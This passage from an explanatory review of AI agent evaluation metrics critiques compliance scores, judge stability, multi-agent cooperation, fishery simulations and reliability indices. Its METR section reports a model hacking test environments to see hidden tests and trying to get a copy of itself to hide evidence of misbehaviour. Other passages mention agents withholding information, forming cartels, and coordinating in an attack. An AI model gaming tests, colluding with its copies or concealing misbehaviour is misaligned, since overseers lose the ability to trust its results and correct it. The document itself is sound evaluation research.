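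$$S_{\text{harm}}=1-\mathbb E[w_i\mid v_i\ne\emptyset],\qquad R_{\text{saf}}=1-(1-S_{\text{comp}})(1-S_{\text{harm}})$$

On all three, higher is better.

The harm-severity score can fall when an agent improves, because it averages only over runs with violations. Suppose an agent does 100 tasks and commits a minor violation in eight and a grave one in two. Compliance is 0.90. The average weight over the ten runs with violations is $(8\times0.25+2\times1)/10=0.4$, so the severity score is 0.6, and overall safety is $1-0.1\times0.4=0.96$. If the developer fixes all eight minor violations, compliance rises to 0.98 and overall safety also rises to 0.98, but the severity score drops to 0 because only the grave violations are left.

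Rabanser and colleagues average severity only over runs with violations, because including many clean runs would obscure how harmful the violations are. That is a sensible aim, but it means that comparisons of agents' severity scores should also include how often each agent breaks the rules.

The overall score avoids this problem because it is 1 minus the average weight across all runs, but it depends heavily on the weights. An agent with eight minor violations in 100 runs and no grave ones would score 0.98, the same as the agent with two grave ones. With these weights, giving a customer's data to a stranger counts the same as four minor violations, which few airlines would accept.

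GPT-4o judges the runs with two prompts. With the first, it receives a list of the rules and looks for evidence of violations. With the second, it looks for any errors, including timeouts and faulty calculations, and rates each from 0 to 10. The second prompt describes ratings of 6 to 8 as high severity, with exposure of personal data as an example, but the formula gives them the medium weight of 0.5. Multiplying the results of the two prompts gives the average harm from broken rules only if both prompts flag the same runs.

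On τ-bench's airline tasks, the judge looked for unauthorised changes to bookings, wrong amounts of money, skipped identity checks and cases where a customer talked the agent out of following a policy. Recent frontier models broke far fewer rules than older ones, and each company's most capable models complied best. Most violations were low or moderate in severity. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model.

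An agent that issues a wrong refund breaks a rule and usually fails the task as well, so some of the improvement in compliance probably reflects better arithmetic and a better grasp of fares. Identity checks are a clearer test of compliance, because an agent may skip one and still complete the task correctly. It might skip the check because the caller already knows the booking number, although a thief could have guessed that number.

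The sample is too small to estimate the rate of rare, grave violations well. Each agent attempted each of 26 tasks five times, for a total of 130 runs. Even if an agent committed no grave violations in 130 independent runs, its true rate could be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an airline that handles a thousand conversations a day would have about 23 grave violations daily.

### Whether judges give stable verdicts and reasons

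If an LLM judge decides what counts as a violation, repeating the audit should give the same result. Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, tested this at Workday, which makes human resources software. Four language models wrote 320 performance reviews and career statements for 80 invented employees. Each model then judged every text 90 times, answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether the text stayed within 200 words or had a constructive tone, and giving a reason for each answer.

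On average, a judge gave the same verdict more than 99% of the time, on both factual questions and matters of taste. To see whether the reasons were also stable, Shergadwala grouped similar explanations and measured the share of runs in the largest group. The share was 99% for a question about whether a review contained a particular phrase, but 19% for the 200-word limit, because a judge might count 185 words in one run and 192 in the next while passing the text both times. For questions of taste, the share ranged from 35% to 83%.

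When a judge's reasons vary between runs, the variation is a bigger worry for word counts than for qualitative judgments. A text has only one word count, so at most one of the judge's differing figures can be right, and near the limit a miscount would change the verdict. But a career statement may contain several action-oriented verbs, so a judge can cite "transform" in one run and "lead" in another without contradiction.

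Stable verdicts aren't necessarily correct, since a judge that approved everything would agree with itself perfectly. On one question, about whether a headline began with an active verb, agreement was 99.80%, but Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.523. Shergadwala calls the low figure an artefact of lopsided answers. In a compliance audit, though, the judge is there to find the rare failures, and a low kappa suggests it may not flag the same ones each time.

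Shergadwala recommends using code for every rule that code can check and keeping LLM judges for questions of meaning and style. For Mei's shop, a program could confirm that the agent sent her a message before it filed the return, and a judge could decide whether her reply meant yes. The study doesn't show how reliable that judge would be, because it left out conditional rules ("if this happens, do that"). When the action is missing, a judge may be unable to tell whether the agent ignored the rule or the rule never applied. Many of the rules that matter for agents are conditional, including the one about asking Mei first.

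### When cheating counts as success

Rule-breaking can also distort measures of ability. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

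METR's standard practice is to count runs in which the model cheated as failures, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this is about the same as the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. Counting the runs as successes raised the estimate to over 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because this removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

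METR considers none of the three figures robust. Marking cheating as failure is similar to measuring completion under policy, and it suits a buyer who wants to know how much acceptable work the model will do. But it may underestimate ability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. Counting cheating as success mostly measures how well the model finds holes in the tests. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often models cheat, so the 11.3-hour figure partly depends on that wording. METR judged from other benchmark results that OpenAI shared, and from the general trend, that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

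All these scores count only detected violations. The incidents OpenAI disclosed to METR included attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly and that OpenAI noticed. It warned that it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid being caught.

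## Coordination and fairness among several agents

Most of the scores so far describe one agent at a time, although GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts to enlist another copy of itself involved two. Mei's shop might use one agent for refunds and another for stock, and both might have to deal with an agent that Mei sends to shop for her. Scores for such groups cover coordination and fairness.

### Counting messages, roles and agreement

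The simplest coordination measures count how many messages a handoff between agents takes, how often the agents agree, or how many different roles they take on. Rath's stability index includes counts of this kind. These counts can be computed without a judge, but it's often unclear whether a high number is good.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) measures cooperation by counting completed tasks in a game where agents lose nothing by helping each other. Ten copies of one model play 20 rounds and hold 100 pieces of information between them. Each agent always has two tasks, each needing four particular pieces, and a public directory lists who holds what. Agents can request pieces, send copies of their own and submit finished tasks as often as they like, and they are told to maximise the group's total revenue. A simple program that requests everything it needs,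 answers every request and submits finished tasks immediately completes about 204 tasks, which serves as the ceiling.

Two other versions each automated half of the exchange. With automatic requests, the system requested every missing piece and the agents decided whether to send it. With automatic replies, every request got a truthful answer, so the agents only had to ask and submit.

| Model | Tasks, % of ceiling | Messages per task | Response rate | % of ceiling, automatic requests | % of ceiling, automatic replies |
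|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 3.1 | 108.1% | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 3.5 | 87.7% | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 4.4 | 94.6% | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 10.3 | 52.0% | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 10.6 | 45.4% | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 5.0 | 65.9% | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 29.0 | 60.1% | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 24.0 | 77.0% | 30.1 | 14.4 |
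| Perfect program | 100 | 7.7 | 100% | 100 | 100 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro sent the fewest messages per task, less than half as many as the perfect program. It had been asking for too little, since it rose from 79% to 99% of the ceiling once the system made its requests. o3's groups sent 29 messages per task, a high ratio mainly because they finished so few tasks. They sent fewer messages in total than the perfect program did.

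*MASBench* (2026) divides a group's performance score by the length of its messages, in thousands of tokens. By that measure, a group that scores 40 with 500 tokens of messages beats one that scores 90 with 2,000. That ranking makes sense only if saving 1,500 tokens matters more than scoring 50 points higher.

Yadav and colleagues conclude from the automated versions that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini withhold information even though they gain nothing by it. All three models could ask and submit well, but their groups did badly when the models only had to reply. The agents' private reasoning also contained explicit decisions to withhold information, though the researchers accept that such reasoning may rationalise a choice rather than cause it.

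The evidence that o3-mini withholds information is weaker than it is for the other models. In ordinary play, o3-mini answered about 95% of requests and reached half the ceiling, but it fell to 17% when the requests became automatic. A model that habitually withheld information should have done so in both versions. The response rate could hide some refusals because it also counts pieces that agents send without being asked, which is how Gemini exceeded 100%. But the automatic version may have sent o3-mini more requests than it could handle. Varying the number of requests would help distinguish unwillingness from overload.

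The distinction matters because the two problems have different remedies. Step-by-step instructions roughly doubled the output of models that had trouble carrying out the task, while a small bonus for sharing helped those that withheld. The paper's other main claim, that capability doesn't predict cooperation, rests on a correlation of 0.16 across eight models from 2025. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8.

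Counts of roles are also hard to interpret. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) compared several ways of organising a group of agents. In one, a coordinator assigns roles to agents that work in parallel. In another, agents work one after another, see what earlier agents have finished, and choose their own role or sit out. With 16 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents, an LLM judge scored the quality of the sequential groups' work at 0.875 and that of the coordinated groups at 0.767.

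Across the experiments, groups of eight agents invented 5,006 role names. Dochkina interprets this as flexible specialisation, but different names, such as "refund specialist" and "returns adviser", may describe the same job. She also treats sitting out as a sign of maturity, since Sonnet did so 8.6% of the time and the weaker GLM-5 only 0.8%. Yet she reports that weak models sit out too often. The rate alone doesn't show whether the right agents sat out.

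The sequential groups' advantage may not come from choosing roles, either. Unlike the coordinated agents, their agents could see one another's finished work. In a separate comparison with fixed roles, letting agents choose their roles raised Sonnet's quality only from 0.574 to 0.594 and lowered GLM-5's from 0.574 to 0.519.

Agreement is the most misleading count. If the refund agent and the stock agent both misread the shop's returns policy in the same way, they'll agree perfectly and Mei will get the wrong refund. Copies of one model are especially likely to share a mistake.

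### Grading teamwork with a judge

A judge can read what the agents wrote to each other, which a count leaves out. *MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025) scores groups of agents on six kinds of task: drafting research proposals, building in the video game Minecraft, diagnosing database faults, writing software, bargaining, and playing Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to identify hidden enemies. An LLM judge rates each group's communication and planning on five-point scales. The coordination score is the average of the two ratings multiplied by 20.

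This score can be high when the work is poor. In Minecraft, Llama 3.1 70B had the highest coordination score of five models, 75.0, but scored 0.21 out of 100 on the task. GPT-4o mini scored 61.5 for coordination and 33.6 on the task. On the software tasks, ranking the models by coordination exactly reversed their ranking by results. GPT-4o mini wrote the best software and had the lowest coordination score, while GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the worst and had the highest. Perhaps weaker groups discuss problems that stronger ones solve without discussion, or the judge gives higher scores to messages that sound organised.

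Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that coordination can't make up for a lack of ability. They still call their coordination score a good indicator of task performance because, they say, one model leads on both measures in three of the six scenarios. Their published figures show this in only two, bargaining and Werewolf.

They checked the judge against people on 60 games of Werewolf, with two people rating each game. They report that the judge's average communication scores differed from people's by at most 0.38 points, but their table shows a gap of 0.61 for GPT-4o mini, which people gave 3.61 and the judge 3.00. The judge also gave Llama 3.1 8B 3.00, although people rated it almost a point lower than GPT-4o mini. Even close agreement on Werewolf would be weak evidence that the judge can assess a conversation about software.

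The benchmark also tracks who contributes to each stage of the work. A language model divides the task into $M$ milestones and records the number, $n_j$, to which agent $j$ contributed. For a group of $N$ agents, the score is

$$\text{KPI}=\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{j=1}^{N}n_j$$

This formula penalises dividing the work. If four agents share eight milestones and each completes two alone, the group scores 0.25. If all four contribute to every milestone, the group scores 1, and so does a single agent that completes every milestone by itself.

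### Whether a group beats its members

The most direct test compares the group with the same model working alone. Zhu and colleagues ran one, three, five and seven agents on 20 research-proposal tasks. The task score rose gradually with more agents, the coordination score rose sharply from one agent to three, and the milestone score fell.

Only the task score is good evidence about the value of teamwork. A lone agent's coordination score is low by definition, because the benchmark gives zero for communication when there is none. The milestone score tends to fall as a group grows because the formula divides by the number of agents. It would fall even if the agents divided the work perfectly, though Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop to the added complexity of working together.

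A fair comparison also has to give the lone agent the same budget as the team. Suppose a model solves 40% of tasks alone and a team of three solves 70%. If the three attempts are independent and a reliable check can pick out a correct answer, three agents that never communicate would solve $1-0.6^3$, or 78%. In that case, the team's discussions would have made it worse, despite its large lead over the lone agent.

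Dochkina's largest groups scored almost the same for quality, 0.964 with 64 agents and 0.967 with 256, though about 45% of the agents in the groups of 256 did nothing. She presents this as growth without loss of quality, but these were the easiest tasks in the study, and scores so near the maximum of 1 left extra agents almost no room to help. Without a single-agent comparison, it's also unclear whether the tasks needed a group.

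### Information that only the group carries

A group of agents could have useful structure that doesn't show in its messages or its success rate. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) looks for such structure in a guessing game. Ten agents each choose a whole number from 0 to 50, and their numbers have to add up to a hidden target. They can't communicate and don't know how many others are playing. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

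In this game, ten agents that all guess the same number will miss most targets. Suppose the target is 247. If everyone guesses 25, the total is 250, and if everyone guesses 24, it is 240. Agents that reason identically will alternate between the two forever. To reach 247, they have to respond to the same feedback in different ways, for example with seven guessing 25 and three guessing 24.

Riedl's tests use mutual information, written $I$, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. One test calculates

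$$S=I(V_t;V_{t+1})-\sum_{k=1}^{n}I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1})$$

Here $V_t$ is the group's error in round $t$, and $X_{k,t}$ is how far agent $k$'s guess was from an equal share of the target. A positive score means that the group's error in one round predicts its error in the next better than the individual guesses do, even when the guesses' separate contributions are added up.

If the next result depends only on whether two coins match, neither coin alone gives any information about it, but the pair gives one bit, so $S=1$. If ten identical agents each perfectly predict a one-bit result, $S=1-10=-9$. A negative score may only reflect overlap between the agents, so it doesn't rule out useful structure.

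Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The first contained only the game's instructions and a search strategy. The second added a different persona for each agent, and the third kept the personas and added an instruction to consider what the other agents might guess. He compared each group's score with scores from shuffled versions of its records.

Only 3.5% of the 600 groups showed a significant result on their own at the 5% level, fewer than expected by chance, though the combined result was highly significant. This can happen if many groups have a slight effect in the same direction, but a small systematic error in the shuffled comparison would produce the same pattern.

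To guard against such errors, Riedl repeated the analysis with several other baselines, and most of the results held up. In one check, however, the outcome depended on the baseline. This check used a different test, which looks at pairs of agents, and sorted guesses into three categories instead of two. When Riedl removed steady trends over time, groups with the first two prompts passed and those told to consider others failed. When he compared the groups with simulated agents that each follow the feedback independently, the results reversed. He considers the second baseline stricter.

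Another test measured how well three agents' guesses predict the group's next error. The guesses predicted it only in groups told to consider others. But three agents' guesses predicted it no better than those of the best pair among them, which suggests that the agents were aligning with one another rather than forming a more complex structure.

The coordination scores are only weakly linked to performance. Success rates didn't differ significantly between the three prompts, so a prompt can change the scores without clearly changing how often the group wins. Across groups, neither complementary nor overlapping information predicted success by itself, but the combination did (p = 0.014). Riedl doesn't claim that groups outperform a single agent. In this game they wouldn't, because one agent that could name the total itself would find any target from 0 to 500 within nine guesses.

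*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) uses the study as a model for testing whether a group is more than the sum of its parts. Most agents' work is harder to analyse than a guessing game. For agents that write emails or code, an evaluator would first have to sort the steps into a few categories, and the score would depend on the choice of categories.

None of these measures shows whether the group's aim is acceptable. In the game Werewolf, the werewolves can coordinate very well to deceive the other players. In August 2026, METR reported that AI agents supposed to be isolated from one another had coordinated in a real attack on a company.

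### Scoring how a group shares its gains

Fairness scores start from what each agent gained. The Gini coefficient compares every pair of agents. If agent $i$ gains $x_i$ and there are $n$ agents, it is

$$G=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j|x_i-x_j|}{2n\sum_i x_i}$$

It is 0 when everyone gains the same, so evaluators often report $1-G$ as an equality score. Jain's index, which engineers use for sharing network capacity, is

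$$J=\frac{\left(\sum_i x_i\right)^2}{n\sum_i x_i^2}$$

A third measure, the welfare of the worst-off, is simply the smallest gain.

If four agents gain 10, 20, 30 and 40, the differences between their gains add up to 200 when each pair is counted in both directions, so $G=200/(2\times4\times100)=0.25$ and the equality score is 0.75. The squares of the gains add up to 3,000, so Jain's index is $100^2/(4\times3000)$, or 0.83. The worst-off agent gains 10.

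If each of the four agents instead gains 1, equality and Jain's index both rise to their maximum of 1, even though every agent gains less than before. The smallest gain reflects this loss, falling from 10 to 1. But it depends only on the worst-off agent, so it is the same for four agents that gain 10 each as for the original group.

Neither equality nor Jain's index can fall to zero. If one agent takes everything, both equal $1/n$, which is 0.5 for two agents and 0.1 for ten. Scores for groups of different sizes therefore aren't directly comparable.

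A high Gini coefficient can also be misleading when agents complete few tasks. In the information-sharing game, GPT-4.1-mini had by far the highest coefficient, 0.443, but its ten agents completed only about 12 tasks between them. Distributing 12 tasks at random among ten agents gives an average coefficient of about 0.44, so the score is no evidence that the group favoured any agent.

### Sharing a lake

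*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) applied an equality score to a group of agents sharing a resource they can use up. In the fishing version of its simulation, GovSim, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit, unless fewer than 5 tons are left, in which case they never recover. Other versions replace the fish with pasture for sheep or clean water in a river shared by factories.

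The group can safely take 50 tons a month from a full lake, or 600 over the 12 months of a run. Efficiency is the total catch divided by 600, capped at 1. Survival is the number of months the lake lasts, and equality is one minus the Gini coefficient. The table shows averages over 15 runs per model, five in each version of the game.

| Model | Runs lasting 12 months | Months survived | Gain per agent | Efficiency | Equality |
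|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0% | 1.0 | 20.0 | 16.7% | 90.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 1.0 | 20.0 | 16.7% | 91.0% |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 3.9 | 31.5 | 26.2% | 91.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 | 58.5 | 48.8% | 91.4% |
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 | 66.0 | 55.0% | 94.4% |

Claude 3 Haiku's groups destroyed the resource in the first month of every run but still scored 91.0% for equality, almost as high as Claude 3 Opus, because their agents were about equally poor. Each ended with about 20 units, while agents in a careful group could have had 120 each.

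Even that equality may not come from the agents. *Kant-Q* (2026), a later study that reuses the fishery, reports that when agents ask for more fish than the lake contains, the simulator gives each ton to a randomly chosen agent that still wants more. If five agents all ask for far more than they can get, this lottery alone produces an average equality of about 90%. The groups that collapsed at once therefore scored close to what they would have if every agent had simply asked for as much as possible.

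GovSim also reports over-use, the share of catches above the sustainable amount. As published, the formula compares each agent's catch with what the whole group could safely take. Five agents that took 20 tons each would empty the lake, but none would exceed the 50-ton threshold, so the formula would give an over-use of zero.

Piatti and colleagues also tested whether good habits last when a newcomer joins. Four GPT-4o agents had three months to establish a routine before the arrival of a fifth, which was instructed to maximise its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare. The share of runs that lasted a year fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and equality fell from 94.4% to 71.7%. In one successful run, the other agents persuaded the newcomer to take less.

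Studies from 2026 have mostly changed the game's rules, so they don't directly show how far newer models have improved on those of 2024. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) lets agents write their own rules, fine those who take too much, transfer resources or expel a member. These powers raised the probability of all five agents surviving by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful, but the advantage disappeared when the lake couldn't feed all five.

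Equality can be the wrong goal when there isn't enough for everyone to survive. If five agents each need 10 tons and only 40 are available, equal shares of 8 leave all five to starve. Giving four agents 10 tons each and the fifth nothing saves four, but lowers the equality score from 1 to 0.8. Whether that is fair depends on how the group chooses who goes without, which the score doesn't measure.

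*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), which studies agents that draw on a shared energy supply, concludes from earlier experiments that stronger reasoning doesn't reliably produce cooperation. It bases this partly on the game by Yadav and colleagues, so it doesn't independently confirm their result.

Other studies give equality different weights. *Theory of Scene* (2026) removes the agents' discussions and scores only survival and total gain, so one agent could take nearly everything without changing the score. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) combines GovSim's measures into one number that emphasises survival and restraint. *Kant-Q* shows why equality needs its own score. A group of simple learning programs, rewarded only for their total catch, kept the lake's fish stock alive for 12 months and averaged 113 tons each, but scored only 70%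 on equality.

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) gives one agent the right to take everything left in the pool, whereas GovSim gives all agents equal rights. In a game with a ruler, inequality may come from the ruler's choices or from the powers the rules grant it. Comparing the ruler's catch with the most the rules allowed it to take would help to distinguish these two causes.

### Fairness to whom

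All these scores treat the agents as the ones who benefit, but agents usually work for people. When ten copies of one model share revenue unevenly, it's hard to say who, if anyone, has lost. A shop may want to split work unevenly if one agent is better at refunds than the others.

Whether a division looks fair can depend on whether we count the agents or the people they represent. Suppose one agent represents a single customer and another represents 99, and they divide $100 equally. Across the two agents, Jain's index is a perfect 1. But the single customer gets $50 while each of the other 99 gets about 51 cents, so across the 100 people the index is 0.04.

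A fairness score may leave out people outside the group. If sellers' agents fixed prices and split the profits evenly, they would score as perfectly fair, even though a buyer such as Mei paid more for her pet bed. This is plausible, since agents formed cartels in Vending-Bench. In GovSim's river version, the equality score compares the factory owners' output and leaves out anyone who drinks the water. An evaluator therefore has to decide whose gains and losses count before choosing an index.

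### Measuring the properties of single agents

In a Cooperative AI Foundation publication, Tilli proposes an alternative to simulated games. It groups the properties worth measuring into five clusters: basic motives, understanding of oneself and others, communication and commitments, response to norms, and strategic skill. The properties include whether an agent dislikes seeing others do well, keeps promises that have come to put it at a disadvantage, punishes rule-breakers, or lets others exploit it.

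Tilli doesn't claim that any property on the list is desirable in itself, because that depends on an agent's other properties and on where it works. For example, an agent that keeps its promises could help a group preserve a lake or help a cartel keep prices high.

Her proposal needs evidence that a property changes what happens in groups, and that a test can measure how much of it an agent has. As an example of the first, she cites Piatti and colleagues' finding that agents manage shared resources better when they consider what would happen if everyone acted as they do.

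That finding may reflect better forecasting rather than greater concern for others. GovSim's hint tells an agent what would happen to the resource if everyone took the same amount, which is part of the calculation the agent would otherwise have to make. *Theory of Scene* leaves the hint out for this reason. Piatti and colleagues themselves attribute most failures in GovSim to poor reasoning about long-term effects.

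The experiment with the greedy newcomer has a similar problem. The newcomer's prompt changed both how strongly it pursued profit and how much weight it gave to others' interests, so the experiment can't show which mattered. A better experiment would change one property at a time and hold general ability constant. To test promise-keeping, for example, researchers could measure it in tasks unrelated to fishing and use the results to predict, before running the simulation, which groups would preserve the lake.

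The difference between what an agent can do and what it tends to do makes this harder. An agent may be able to deceive others but rarely do so. Current models' inclinations come largely from training to be helpful and harmless, so Tilli warns that those inclinations may be a poor guide to future agents trained differently. She also acknowledges that omitting or misdefining an important property could undermine earlier results.

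An agent may also behave differently depending on which agents it is dealing with. It might share freely with copies of itself but withhold from unfamiliar agents, or keep agreements only while others do. Most of the experiments described here put copies of a single model together, so they offer little evidence about the mixed groups that Mei's agent would meet when it shops.

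## Whether the new scores add anything to success rates

A behavioural score is worth measuring only if it gives an evaluator information that the success rate doesn't. The table shows which aspects of behaviour affect the scores of seven benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What it scores | Runs per task | Variation between runs | Task length | Rules | Other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Patches that pass every test | 1 | No | No | No | No |
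| GAIA | Correct short answers | Usually 1 | No | No | No | No |
| τ-bench | Final database and required facts | Up to 8 | Yes, as pass^k | No | Only if a violation changes the result | Simulated customer |
| METR's time horizon | Task length at 50% success | About 8 | Averaged out | Yes | Cheating counts as failure | No |
| Vending-Bench | Money at the end | 5 | Averaged out | One long job | No | Simulated suppliers, and rivals in one version |
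| Princeton suite | Twelve behavioural scores | 5, plus altered versions | Yes | No | Yes | Simulated customer in τ-bench |
| MAC-Bench | Success and rule-breaking | About 5 versions of each scenario | Averaged out | No | Yes | A team of agents |

An evaluator can repeat a task without measuring how much the results vary. METR, for example, only averages them. Khanal and colleagues list METR's study as using one run per task, but it used about eight.

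The MAC-Bench in the table is the compliance benchmark by Zhao and colleagues. An unrelated benchmark, also called *MAC-Bench* (2026), tests how groups of agents collaborate on 48 business and software tasks. It runs each combination of system, model and task only once, so its results can't show whether a team succeeded reliably or by luck.

### The slow rise of the Princeton score

The main finding of Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton is that success rates climbed steadily over 24 months of model releases, while agents' overall reliability scores rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, where Princeton University reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that consistent behaviour is easier with τ-bench's fixed tools than on the open web, but accept that the benchmarks'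 difficulty or the test procedure may also matter.

The overall score is a simple average:

$$R=\frac{R_{\text{con}}+R_{\text{pred}}+R_{\text{rob}}}{3}$$

$R_{\text{con}}$ averages the consistency of outcomes, actions and resources. $R_{\text{pred}}$ is the Brier-based score for stated confidence, and $R_{\text{rob}}$ averages the three robustness ratios.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score and treat it as a separate requirement, so that a good average can't offset violations. If safety made up a quarter of the score, and an agent that had never broken a rule began to commit a grave violation in one run out of a hundred, its safety score would drop from 1 to 0.99, but its overall score would drop by only 0.0025.

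Averaging hides other differences too. The steady and erratic agents both have a 60% success rate. If they were equal on everything except outcome consistency, their overall scores would differ by only about 0.11, because outcome consistency makes up a ninth of the overall score.

Part of the slow rise in reliability comes from how the group built the score, since even Claude 3 Haiku, the least reliable of the 15 agents, started at 0.69. Between Haiku, released in March 2024, and GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, average success on the two benchmarks rose from 17% to 71%, and the overall reliability score rose from 0.69 to 0.84. GPT-5.5 closed about two-thirds of the gap between Haiku and perfect success, and about half of the gap between Haiku and perfect reliability. Reliability still lags on this comparison, but by much less than in the raw numbers.

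About nine-tenths of the rise in reliability came from the Brier-based score, which went from 0.43 to 0.82 and depends on ability as well as self-knowledge. Robustness could hardly improve, since Haiku already scored 0.92. Combined consistency was 0.72 for both agents. The group designed its consistency measures to be independent of success, so an agent's consistency score does not rise just because it goes from failing most tasks every time to completing most of them.

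The arithmetic may also explain some of the difference between the benchmarks. If an agent's average success rate is $a$, its outcome consistency can't fall below $(2a-1)^2$, and it can get a Brier-based score of $1-a(1-a)$ by always stating $a$ as its confidence. Both values are lowest when $a$ is 50%. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, success on GAIA rose from 33% to 63%, crossing 50%, and both values fell slightly. On τ-bench, success rose from 60% to 80%, which raised the minimum outcome consistency from 0.04 to 0.35 and the Brier-based score for a constant answer from 0.76 to 0.84. An improvement in ability can therefore look like a gain in reliability on one benchmark but not on the other.

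The finding that current agents are unreliable doesn't depend on the trend, since even GPT-5.5's outcome consistency is only 0.71.

A single overall score is also hard to interpret. In their paper on what agent scores measure, Zhu and colleagues argue that tests under fixed conditions and tests under deliberately changed conditions support different claims, so their results shouldn't be merged into one ranking. The Princeton group's score merges them by averaging robustness with consistency, but the group also publishes every component.

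### Whether capability and reliability produce different rankings

Khanal and colleagues claim that agents rank substantially differently on capability than on reliability. They measure capability by success on short tasks and reliability by success on very long ones. Both are ordinary success rates, so the comparison tests whether success on short tasks predicts success on long ones, not whether capable agents are reliable.

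The table shows their results, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Success on short tasks | Success on very long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% ± 4.0 | 66.7% ± 9.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% ± 4.5 | 79.8% ± 7.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% ± 4.5 | 82.8% ± 7.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% ± 5.1 | 79.8% ± 7.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8% ± 7.6 | 51.5% ± 9.1 |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% ± 8.6 | 34.3% ± 9.1 |
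| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% ± 8.6 | 54.5% ± 9.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 73.7% ± 8.1 | 55.6% ± 10.1 |
| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% ± 10.1 | 8.1% ± 5.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% ± 8.1 | 8.1% ± 5.6 |

The two rankings mostly agree, with a correlation of about 0.80. One of the paper's main examples of a change in rank is GLM-4.5 Air, which falls from first to fourth. But on short tasks it led Kimi and MiniMax by only one task out of 99, and DeepSeek by two. Another example is Llama 3.3 70B. The paper says it recovers from fifth or sixth place to third or fourth, but in the paper's own table it goes from seventh to sixth.

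Some differences between models show up only on long tasks. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B differed by one task on short tasks but by 20 points on very long ones, where their confidence intervals don't overlap. Someone choosing between them for long jobs should test them on long jobs, but an ordinary success rate is enough for that if the benchmark contains tasks of the right length.

Evaluators can compare capability with reliability by ranking agents on the same tasks by both pass@1, the single-run success rate, and pass^k. Li and colleagues' Thinkingbox benchmark provides both measures for current models. Claude Opus 5 ranks above Kimi-K3 on both, but its pass^20 was about 71% of its pass@1, while Kimi-K3's was only about 31%. Nobody could have predicted that difference from pass@1 alone.

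### Whether capable agents will be reliable anyway

One objection to measuring reliability separately is that it will become redundant as agents improve. An agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and it can be perfectly calibrated by always stating full confidence. Rabanser and colleagues compare this to fairness in classifiers, since a classifier that makes no errors can't make more errors about one group of people than another.

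They reply that the argument holds only when accuracy is nearly perfect, and that agents are far from perfect on realistic benchmarks. They expect this to continue because researchers keep designing harder tests. Below that level, two agents with the same accuracy can differ in ways that matter to users, as the steady and the erratic agent do. An agent may also do well on a benchmark's exact wording and much worse on a paraphrase.

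The reliability an agent needs depends on how often people use it. For a given average success rate, the table shows the range of possible chances that the agent will succeed at a task eight times in a row. The chance is lowest if the agent is equally likely to succeed at every task, and highest if it always succeeds at some tasks and always fails at the rest.

| Average success | Lowest possible pass^8 | Highest possible pass^8 |
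|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2% | 60% |
| 80% | 17% | 80% |
| 90% | 43% | 90% |
| 95% | 66% | 95% |
| 99% | 92% | 99% |

If an agent's accuracy is 99%, that figure nearly determines its chance of succeeding eight times in a row. But its chance of succeeding a hundred times in a row could be anywhere from 37% to 99%, so a shop that handles thousands of returns would still want to know how consistent its agent was.

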